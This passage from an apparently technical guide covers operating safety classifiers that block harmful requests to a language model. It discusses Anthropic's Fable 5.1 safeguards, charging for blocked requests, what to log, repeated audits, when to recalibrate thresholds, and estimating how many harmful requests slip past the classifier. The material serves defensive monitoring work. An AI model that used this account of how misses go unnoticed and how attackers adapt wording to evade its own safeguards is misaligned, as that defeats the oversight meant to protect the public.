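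Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 shows k moving the other way for the requests still blocked. Because the model was better at cyberattacks, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin. The safeguards still produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, so the classifier must have improved, or its scope must have narrowed, enough to outweigh the wider margin.

Anthropic also changed its billing. At launch, it charged nothing for a request blocked before the model had produced any output. By September it was charging for such blocks in biology, frontier language-model development and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. It charges for them to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards, and only in categories where it measures few false positives. Blocked cybersecurity requests remain free, and the list of charged categories may change as Anthropic repeats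 its measurements.

Charging for blocked requests discourages repeated attempts, which could lower π, but it also raises the cost of each false flag. At Fable 5's price of $10 per million input tokens, a blocked request of 412 tokens costs 0.4 cents, and a million of them cost about $4,100. That might discourage bulk probing but not one determined person. Anthropic uses "false positive" to mean a flag on content outside the classifier's intended scope. That scope includes dual-use virology, so a legitimate virologist can pay for a blocked request that doesn't count as a false positive.

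### What to log and which audits to repeat

For each request, the operator should log the score from every stage as log-odds, the threshold and classifier version, the category, the action taken, the product and the input length. Logging an account identifier lets the operator recognise repeated attempts. The operator should also log which model answered because, as Bricken and colleagues point out, statistics based on the requested model are wrong whenever a fallback occurs. Counting refusals would miss some fallbacks, since later turns in the same conversation can go straight to the weaker model without a new refusal.

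Privacy rules limit how long text is available for labelling. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* notes that, at launch, Anthropic required all traffic to be kept for 30 days. With Fable 5.1, eligible business customers could choose zero retention, and Anthropic planned a system in which customers store the data and by default do any human review themselves. An operator with similar rules has to label samples before the text is deleted, and will have no labels from some customers.

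Four measurements need repeating:

1. The prevalence, from a random or weighted audit of all traffic, with the sample sizes given earlier.
2. The false positive rate at the current cut-off, separately for each product and range of input lengths.
3. The miss rate, from new attacks by testers who can see the system's responses and adapt.
4. The inputs to k, especially how much help the model gives beyond other available tools.

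Reusing old attacks for the third measurement would miss the drift it is meant to detect. Fable 5.1's classifiers got the top score on Anthropic's own test of harmful cyber requests, so rerunning that test can show that a classifier has broken, but not that attackers have found new wording. Old benign traffic can also differ from current traffic. Anthropic measured false flags on defensive coding using sessions from Opus 4.7 and 4.8, whose users may ask for simpler things than Fable's users do.

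### When to recalibrate

A sudden change in the flag rate is the easiest warning sign to monitor, but it mostly reveals changes in benign traffic. In the running example, the classifier flags about 890 requests in a million, with a standard deviation of about 30 from chance alone. If 1 benign request in 1,000 becomes a hard negative with a mean score of 2.5, the count rises by about 260, clearly more than chance variation. If harmful requests double, the count rises by 80, which is borderline. If attackers lower their mean score to 3, the count falls by 36, which looks like ordinary variation.

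The operator therefore can't wait for the flag rate to change before taking new measurements. It should take them whenever it deploys a new classifier version, a more capable model or a new product, and whenever someone reports a bypass. It should also take them when another company releases a comparable model, because that lowers k.

A policy change also requires relabelling. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) took effect on November 12 and drew on new patterns of misuse in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance. Most of its changes clarify existing rules, but even a clarification can change how reviewers label borderline requests. To compare prevalence before and after a policy change, reviewers need to label the same sample under both versions.

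The operator doesn't need to respond to small changes in kπ right away. In the running example, kπ has to change by a factor of about 2.2 to move the best cut-off by 0.2, and moving the cut-off that far changes the cost by 10% or less. When the change is larger, the operator should re-estimate every term before moving the threshold. If attackers seem to be responding to the threshold itself, one of the minimax rules may suit better than an average.

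### Learning from requests the classifier passed

Flagged requests are easy to collect and review, but they don't include the harmful requests the classifier missed, so retraining on them alone won't teach it to catch those. User feedback also leaves out misses. Anthropic invites people to report wrongly blocked requests and uses the reports to narrow its safeguards, but nobody who gets a harmful answer will report that the classifier should have stopped it. An operator who adjusted the threshold only in response to complaints would keep raising it.

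The weighted audits described earlier fill this gap if the sample includes requests that the first stage of a cascade didn't flag. For one of its tests of vulnerability finding, Anthropic used traffic selected by its monitoring probes. This is a reasonable way to find relevant requests, but the sample excludes any that the probes missed.

A second detector that works differently can help estimate how many harmful requests the classifier misses. Suppose the classifier catches 44 harmful requests, the second detector catches 50, and both catch 30 of the same ones. If the two detectors' misses are independent, the total number of harmful requests is about 44 × 50/30, or 73. Detectors tend to miss the same well-disguised requests, though, so the true total is probably higher.

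Outside testers, such as the Amazon researchers, find misses that neither detector flags. Anthropic now invites security researchers to submit suspected bypasses through a reporting programme. These cases are useful for retraining but can't show prevalence, because the testers went looking for them.

Before switching to a retrained classifier, the operator should run it alongside the old one on the same traffic without letting it block anything. Reviewers can then concentrate on the requests that the two classify differently. The new classifier needs its own threshold, because a threshold of 3.15 may give it a quite different false positive rate from the old one's.
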